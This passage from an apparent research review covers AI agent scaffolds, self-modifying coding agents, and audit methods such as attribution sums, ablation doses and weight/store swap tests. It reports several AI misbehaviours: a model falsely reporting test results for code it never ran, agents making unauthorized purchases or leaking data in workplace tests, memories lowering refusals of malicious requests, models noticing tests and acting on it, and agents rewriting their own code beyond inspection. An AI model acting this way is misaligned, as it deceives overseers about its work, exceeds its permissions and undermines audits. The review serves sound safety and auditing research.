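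The program in the last row of the table chooses every move without running a model. Flash wrote it before the games began. The Minesweeper version marks all the unknown cells around a revealed number as mines if their count equals that number. If it has already found all the mines around a number, it marks the other neighbors as safe. It also compares overlapping clues, and when no cell is certainly safe, it picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. For cells far from any clue, it bases the estimate on a fixed total of 10 mines, which is labeled in a code comment as standard for an 8-by-8 board. On a board with 20 mines, those estimates would be wrong, and Flash's activations could not explain the mistake because Flash would not be running.

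The code's average lead over GPT-5.2 with high reasoning comes from three of the 16 games, which it won by large margins, including 0.597 to 0.183 in the sliding-tile puzzle. It did equally well in eight games and worse in five, including a game about choosing between uncertain payoffs, which it lost 0.459 to 1.000. Lou and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with high reasoning only five times per game, compared with 20 for the code.

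Other researchers have automated the search for scaffolds on broader tasks. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold tried so far. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote new scaffolds for a model whose weights never changed. A typical search tried about 60 scaffolds. In a text-classification search, the best scaffold reached 56.7% accuracy when the agent had the full logs and 41.3% when it saw only code and scores.

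On the final test for that task, GPT-OSS-120B had to sort legal cases, symptom descriptions and chemical reactions into categories. Its average accuracy was 27.4% with a bare prompt, 40.9% with the best human-designed scaffold and 48.6% with the scaffold the search found. All the improvement over the human design came from the legal cases and symptoms, while accuracy on chemical reactions fell from 16% to 14%. On nine datasets the search had not used, the new scaffold averaged 73.1%, compared with 67.0% for the bare prompt.

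Lee and colleagues also searched for a scaffold that retrieves worked examples for olympiad mathematics. The scaffold they found raised the average accuracy of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. Plain keyword search reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from adding retrieval. The paper describes all five models as held out from the search, but the team had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the scaffold.

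The type of reasoning a task needs affects how much of that reasoning a scaffold can take over. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), various models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, whose average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.8% to 76.3%. All 57 runs beat the model without a scaffold. On tasks whose reasoning a program could carry out by fixed rules, the scaffolds came closest to matching one that people had carefully engineered.

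### A system that rewrites its own scaffold

In those searches, the procedure that improved the scaffold stayed fixed. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own code. It started with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an earlier version of the agent, which studied its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote that feature into its own code. The system kept each new version that could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

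The agent improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real problems in software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The weights stayed frozen throughout. The changes included viewing files by line, replacing exact strings instead of whole files, and having a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

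Zhang and colleagues then ran other models in both the starting agent and the improved one. The score rose from 23.0% to 33.0% for o3-mini and from 19.0% to 59.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's score tripled, but the starting agent was deliberately bare. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal human-designed scaffold. The two results come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a simple, well-made scaffold would have provided most of the gain.

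The system could not edit the rules for keeping versions and choosing which to modify. Some other systems have fewer such limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two, Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure for modifying themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. Someone who inspected that agent's scaffold before the task would not have seen all the code that produced the result.

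Self-modification has also worked with other models. In *Self-Harness* (2026), agents looked for patterns in their own failures, proposed small changes to their scaffolds and kept those that passed tests. Pass rates improved for all three models on all three benchmarks, by up to 132% in relative terms.

Code is easier to inspect than weights because people can read it. Lee and colleagues point out that someone inspecting a scaffold can see any hard-coded answers to test questions. Zhang and colleagues recorded every change to their agents and found no harmful behavior, but they warn that repeated self-modification could make the code too complex to understand.

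### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

The argument that scaffolds matter little rests on studies that compare simple and elaborate scaffolds on the same model. *Beyond the Model* (2026) makes this comparison on SWE-bench. The table gives the gain over mini-SWE-agent in percentage points.

| Elaborate scaffold | Weaker model | Gain | Stronger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.5 |
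| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.1 |
| OpenCode | Qwen3-Max | about 6 | Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 |

In each row, the stronger model gains less than half as much from the elaborate scaffold as the weaker model, though the decline was not smooth in every model family.

The survey that reported the mini-SWE-agent score finds a similar pattern in published results. GPT-4o solved 23.2% to 38.8% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus models solved 73.2% to 77.6%. The Opus range mixes versions 4 and 4.5, so part of that small difference may come from the model rather than the scaffold. More complex scaffolds did not reliably do better than simple ones.

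Results on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks at a computer's command line, don't fit this pattern. Lee and colleagues list these pass rates for four scaffolds, the last of which came from their own search:

| Scaffold | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.5% | 58.0% |
| Terminus 2 | 28.3% | 62.9% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 33.7% | 74.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 37.6% | 76.4% |

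Replacing Terminus 2 with Terminus-KIRA added 5.4 points for Haiku, the weaker model, and 11.8 for Opus. Each model's score rose by about 19% in relative terms, so here the stronger model gained more in points and about the same in proportion. These are mostly leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment, and Lee and colleagues searched for their scaffold on the same 89 tasks that they report. (The benchmark has also moved on. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) cites StateM, which reached 95.3% on version 2.1 by improving the scaffold.)

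Elaborate scaffolds may stop helping once a model can do most of a task with a simple one, which would fit the results on both benchmarks. Opus models had reached that point on SWE-bench, while Opus 4.6 still had room to improve on TerminalBench-2. If this explanation is right, the scaffold's contribution depends on how hard the task is for the model, and a stronger model could still gain a great deal on harder tasks.

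*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tests whether the choice of scaffold affects scores less for frontier models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that it found differences of up to 28 points between scaffolds running the same model. That figure is the maximum across five models, so it doesn't show whether the gaps shrink as models get stronger, but it does show that scaffolds can still matter a lot outside programming. *Mingbird* also cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed between scaffolds. The GAIA paper cites a study of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks in which the ranking stayed stable while the scores shifted. A model's place on a leaderboard may therefore depend on its scaffold, but the evidence on how often this happens is mixed.

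These studies measure what an elaborate scaffold adds to a simple one, which leaves out the steps that both perform. A small difference between two scaffolds therefore doesn't mean that either contributes little. Even mini-SWE-agent runs the model's commands and returns the results, and without a scaffold, a model could describe a repair but not make it.

### Whether safety belongs to the model or the system

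If part of an agent's behavior comes from its scaffold and surroundings, testing the model alone may not establish whether the agent is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies how people will use the model. For example, a model's input doesn't show whether a math problem is homework. When a model writes a business email, its input also doesn't include the page the email will link to, which may be fraudulent. To stop the model from writing emails that link to fraudulent pages, developers would have to stop it from writing emails in general. They therefore recommend placing most defenses against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners.

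Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than their title. It mainly concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They accept that models should refuse to produce some kinds of content in any context, and they don't think testing or aligning models is useless.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that choosing between them takes careful judgment. One reason to work on the model is that it still chooses most of an agent's actions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the frozen model chooses the next action at every step, including any tool call. The move checker in *AutoHarness* rejects illegal moves, but Flash still chooses among the legal ones. SWE-bench scores also suggest that the model matters more than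 the scaffold, at least in programming. With mini-SWE-agent as the scaffold, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the score by 24 points, from 52.8% to 76.8%, while scores differed by only 4.4 points between scaffolds running Opus models.

The scaffold controls what goes into the model's prompt. When memories made Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse far fewer malicious requests, the model still decided whether to refuse, but the memories had changed its prompt. Developers could try to fix this by retraining the model to resist misleading memories or by changing how the scaffold presents them. Telling the model to treat memories only as reference, a fix of the second kind, restored only some of the refusals.

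## How can an audit check that the whole computation was covered?

An auditor could examine every weight of the coding agent whose memories lowered its refusal rate and still miss the cause. To catch such omissions, an auditor can list everything that ran, check that the explained contributions add up to the output, ablate the parts the explanation left out, swap parts between versions of the system, and publish what the audit covered. Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes, and each can miss something.

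### Listing every operation

The auditor starts with a trace, a record of everything the system did while answering real requests. The software that runs the model can log each mathematical operation, and the scaffold can log the text it sent, the entries it retrieved and the tools it called. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act has requirements for technical documentation and archived system logs, so some developers may already keep part of this record.

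| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer and chat template | Versions, and the exact tokens the model received |
| Weights | Every file loaded, including lookup tables |
| Numerical format | Precision of weights and activations, and the hardware |
| Sampler | Temperature, other settings and random seed |
| Stores and memory | Contents at the time, search settings and retrieved entries |
| Tools and scaffold | Code versions, calls and results |
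| Filters and fallback models | Settings, and which model wrote each reply |

(The chat template is the fixed text and markers that the scaffold puts around each message.) The auditor then compares this list with the parts that the explanation analyzes. Any listed part that the explanation doesn't analyze is a side component for that explanation.

An auditor can test whether the list of recorded parts is complete by rebuilding the system from them and repeating a request with the same random seed. If the answer differs, the list is probably missing something. Repeating the original run a few times first is worthwhile, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order on each run, which can also change the answer.

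A trace shows only the parts of a system that ran on the chosen requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes filters that can hand a conversation to another model. In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4.8 took over after blocks related to cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 5 took over after blocks related to biology or AI research. A trace of ordinary requests would list only one of the three sets of weights the system can use.

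The list also depends on how finely the software divides the computation. A trace of OpenAI's linear network would show multiplications and additions, but not the underflow that made them nonlinear. A tool that another company runs would appear as one call and one reply, without the computation in between.

### Checking that contributions add up

Suppose a model prefers the right token to a rival by a logit difference of 6.0. With the normalization scale frozen, the auditor divides this difference among the parts of the model:

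| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 |
| Attention | 2.1 |
| MLPs | 1.9 |
| Lookup table | 1.0 |
| Biases | 0.5 |
| Total | 6.0 |

An explanation that covers only attention and MLPs accounts for 4.0 of the 6.0, or 67%. From the shortfall of 2.0, an auditor can tell that the explanation is incomplete, but not which parts are missing.

The requirement that contributions add up is called completeness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built it into integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. The method starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. Along the way it adds up the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each input:

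$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,\qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so an attribution based on the gradient there would be zero, even though the output changes from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$. Along that path, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives the input an attribution of $2\times\tfrac12=1$.

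Completeness, which Sundararajan and colleagues call a sanity check, is a weak check on coverage because the method assigns credit to inputs rather than to parts of the model. The credits add up to the correct total even if much of the computation happens in a lookup table that nobody inspected. Subtracting the baseline also cancels any constant, such as the output bias that helps GPT-2 match word frequencies. To check coverage, an auditor needs a sum over the model's parts that includes the constants, like the one in the report's table.

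Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of a ReLU network splits exactly into an input term and a bias term:

$$f(x;b)=\nabla_x f(x;b)^\top x+\nabla_b f(x;b)^\top b$$

The FullGrad method uses both terms. The earlier function is $f(x)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-x)$ with $a=b=1$. At $x=2$, FullGrad gives 0 to the input, 1 to the constant $a$ and 0 to $b$, whereas integrated gradients gave the whole 1 to the input. Both totals are correct, but integrated gradients divides up the output's difference from the baseline, while FullGrad divides the output itself among the terms that make it up.

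Biases can carry a lot of information even though their values are fixed, because the input determines which ReLUs are active and therefore which biases reach the output. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a model using only its bias term classified more than 30% of images correctly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Srinivas and Fleuret also count implicit biases, such as the averages that BatchNorm stores, and observed that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. FullGrad's images are less complete than its equation because, according to the review, the implementation drops the biases of the fully connected layer.

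An explanation's terms can also add up to the output by definition. For activation functions other than ReLU, Srinivas and Fleuret treat whatever the gradient fails to explain as another implicit bias, so the terms always add up. Error terms do the same in attribution graphs. An auditor should therefore check how much of the total comes from these leftovers. The total can also be correct because omitted parts cancel out. If an explanation leaves out two parts that contribute 1.0 and −1.0, the rest still adds up to the output.

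Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Take the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller number. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of changing the inputs, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that further axioms single out integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives stronger sets of axioms that do single it out, one of which combines completeness with three other requirements.

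Contributions can rank the inputs differently from the model's current sensitivity to them. Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are greater than 1. At both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), the function is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Integrated gradients assigns $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributions of 2.5 and 3.5 at the first point, and 10 and 6 at the second. The contributions add up to the correct total at both points, but they rank $x_1$ above $x_2$ only at the second.

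Finally, the sum stops at the logits, so it leaves out sampling. Suppose the right token and its rival are the only candidates, and the right token's logit is 6.0 higher. At a temperature of 1, the sampler picks the rival about once in 400 draws. At a temperature of 2, which halves the difference, it picks the rival about once in 21 draws, even though the explanation of the logits is the same.

### Removing each omitted part

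The auditor now removes the lookup table, and the logit difference falls by 2.6, from 6.0 to 3.4. The table contributed only 1.0 of that directly. The other 1.6 is lost because later layers use what the table wrote. Attention now contributes 1.3 instead of 2.1, and the MLPs 1.1 instead of 1.9. The table's share of the logit difference is 17% by the sum and 43% by ablation, so a correct sum doesn't measure how much the model depends on a part. But ablation effects don't add up to the total, because the 1.6 that attention and the MLPs lose here would be counted again when the auditor ablates those layers.

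Redundancy can make ablation miss an important part. If the MLPs and the table both store the same fact, removing only one copy may barely change the output. Removing parts in groups can reveal the redundancy, but five omitted parts form 31 possible groups, and 20 form more than a million. In practice, auditors have to choose groups of parts that they suspect overlap, or search for groups whose removal does damage, as Wang and colleagues did.

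Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance by giving later layers inputs that never occurred in training, as probably happened when LongCat-Flash-Lite's table was ablated. Retraining without the part avoids this problem but tests a different model. A more careful ablation needs a way to measure how far a replacement value is from the values the part normally produces.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide such a scale. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. For any replacement value $v$ of such a neuron, they define the dose

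$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value from the other statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Common ablations of the true statement then have very different doses:

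| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Average over a dataset | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 3 | 0 |
| Value from the false statement | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 |

Replacing the neuron's value with the dataset average removes only half of the difference between its values on the true and false statements. Setting it to zero pushes it far beyond its value on the false statement. If the two ablations give different results, it may be because they changed the neuron by different amounts.

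Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the verdict at each dose. Between −1 and 1, most contributions followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later units that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the neurons' signal even without ablation. When the signal weakens, so does the opposition, and the verdict degrades less than expected. Apparent self-repair may therefore be a reduction in existing opposition rather than a backup that switches on after damage. Similarly, in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven had negative slopes.

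The normalization scale explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Rushing and Nanda found that changes in the final scale can repair up to 30% of an attention head's direct effect. The two figures are hard to compare because they are shares of different quantities, and because Rushing and Nanda ablated whole heads while Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons. Ahmad and colleagues also chose later units that promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so opposition may be less common among other units.

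An auditor can apply the same idea to a lookup table by replacing its output with what it returns for a matched phrase, at several strengths, instead of only setting it to zero. If the answer changes gradually while the values stay in their normal range, unfamiliar activations are less likely to explain the change. But this method requires pairs of prompts on which the part behaves differently. It doesn't work for a bias, which has the same value on both prompts, so Δ is zero and the dose is undefined.

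### Swapping weights and stores

When a system's behavior changes after an update, the auditor can combine the weights and stores of the old and new versions in every possible way. Suppose the four combinations refuse harmful requests at these rates:

| | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 95% | 60% |
| Weights B | 93% | 55% |

Replacing store A with store B lowers refusals by 35 points with weights A and by 38 with weights B. Replacing weights A with weights B lowers them by 2 points with store A and by 5 with store B. The averages are

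$$\text{store: }\frac{35+38}{2}=36.5,\qquad \text{weights: }\frac{2+5}{2}=3.5.$$

The average effects of the store and the weights add up to the full drop of 40 points, from 95% to 55%, and the store accounts for most of it. This calculation is the Shapley–Shubik method applied to two changes. If each rate came from 200 separate requests, each average effect would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the effect of the store would be clear, but the effect of the weights could be chance.

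OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a real comparison of this kind. OpenAI ran four models on workplace tasks designed to elicit mistakes such as unauthorized purchases or data leaks. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions for when an agent should ask the user for approval. The table gives the percentage of misaligned outcomes.

| Model | Without policy | With policy |
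|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The rate was 15.8 points lower for Astra with the policy than for Sol without it. Averaging as before attributes 10.2 points to the change of model and 5.6 to the policy. But the policy lowered Sol's rate by 10.8 points and Astra's by only 0.4, so the 5.6-point average is far from its effect on either model. An audit should report the rate for each model with and without the policy, as well as the averages.

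Averages can completely hide the effect of a swap. Suppose both matched systems refuse 95% of requests and both mixed systems refuse 55%. Both average effects are zero, although swapping either part of a matched system lowers refusals by 40 points. This could happen when the parts are fitted to each other. For example, the store in kNN-LM contains vectors from one particular model, and a different model's vectors might not match them. Text stores, prompts and tools are easier to swap, but the auditor should still keep the length of the prompt similar, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did when they replaced memories with other instructions.

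A swap also can't detect anything both versions share. If the same faulty chat template lowers refusals in all four combinations, its effect won't show up in the comparison.

Auditors outside the company may still be able to run swap tests, because these tests require control over the store but not access to activations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) finds that deeper access matters for some audit tasks, while for others, outputs may work just as well if the auditor has enough data and computing power. One result of the second kind concerned a model's fairness gap, which the researchers note is itself a measure of final outputs. Contribution sums and most ablations inside a model need deeper access.

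### Stating what the audit covered

A useful audit report states which parts the auditor examined, which ones the method froze, which ones nobody inspected, and what changes would make the results out of date. For the invented system, part of the statement might look like this:

| Part | Coverage | Repeat the audit if |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | Contributions measured on listed prompts | Anyone changes the weights |
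| Lookup table | Removed as a whole; individual rows not tested | Anyone changes its rows |
| Normalization scale | Frozen in the sum, recomputed in the ablation | The normalization method changes |
| Retrieval store | Versions A and B swapped | Enough entries change |
| Sampler | Not inspected | The settings change |

The row for the store needs a number in place of "enough", because an agent may add memories every day and a full audit after each one would be impractical. One option is to repeat a short refusal test on a schedule and after, say, every 20 new entries. The customer service simulation by Shao and colleagues showed that a single early test is not enough. People can also tamper with parts outside the weights after an audit, so the statement should identify the exact version of each part.

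Changes outside the weights have already made parts of published reports obsolete. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 and revised it two days later, because a safeguard for AI development work had changed and now switched the conversation to an Opus model. Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models that had the earlier safeguard, since it no longer applied, and updated the card's account of related welfare concerns.

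OpenAI likewise added an appendix to the Astra card when it built always-on agents, called dots, on the same model. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, after finding that the evaluation was misconfigured. The inventory should therefore include the test setup.

### What published audits examine

Most audits of large general-purpose models test their capabilities on standard benchmarks, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). Some also examine weights, architectures or training data, but auditors have limited access to some other parts of the platform. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of system integration audits, lists a broader audit of police facial recognition and another of software that a British radiology company used to detect bleeding in the skull.

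OpenAI's Astra card describes which safeguards were present in many of its tests, and these differ:

| Test | Setup |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | No system-level safeguards |
| Jailbreaks | No production safeguards |
| Users under 18 | Under-18 protections in place |
| Deceiving users | No standard developer prompt |
| Workplace tasks | With and without the confirmation policy |

The deception tests left out a developer prompt that OpenAI designed to prevent deception and includes in all its own products. The deception rates therefore describe the model without a safeguard that its users would normally have. Leaving out safeguards makes sense when the purpose is to test the model itself, and OpenAI explains that its jailbreak tests measure only one layer of protection.

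Anthropic tested both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and the systems around them. The two models have identical weights but different safeguards, as do their successors in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The main behavioral audit used about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. A smaller audit of about 720 added the filters and, for Fable, the fallback models. Falling back caused minor regressions on several measures because the fallback model was less aligned. In separate tests on claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. The parts around a model can make a system behave better or worse than tests of the model alone would suggest.

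The names of the two configurations don't fully specify what Anthropic tested. One part of the card describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in certain domains, and another describes it as having none. In the smaller audit, Mythos 5.1 ran with every filter except those for cybersecurity. A table of the filters active in each test would remove the ambiguity.

Tests can also replace part of the system with an imitation. In one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used another Claude model to simulate the results of tool calls. Opus 4.7 wrote that it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts, compared with about 1% for three earlier models, mostly because of inconsistencies in the simulated results. An inventory should list the simulated tools as a difference between the tested system and the one people use.

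Anthropic's studies of model internals cover less than the behavioral tests do. For Claude Mythos Preview, the summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer of a post-training snapshot, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator apply the method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which describes activations in words, to transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. All the activations came from an early snapshot, so this analysis did not inspect the released weights. In one transcript, the model reported test results for a browser game it had rewritten, although it had no tool for running code. The activations decoded to text that described the results as fabricated. A trace would also have exposed the false report by showing that no code ran, but it couldn't have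 shown what the model represented internally.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored such readings for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored at or above the level meant to indicate a link to a concrete choice. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Estimating that would require an intervention, such as weakening the representation of being tested and rerunning the same scenarios.
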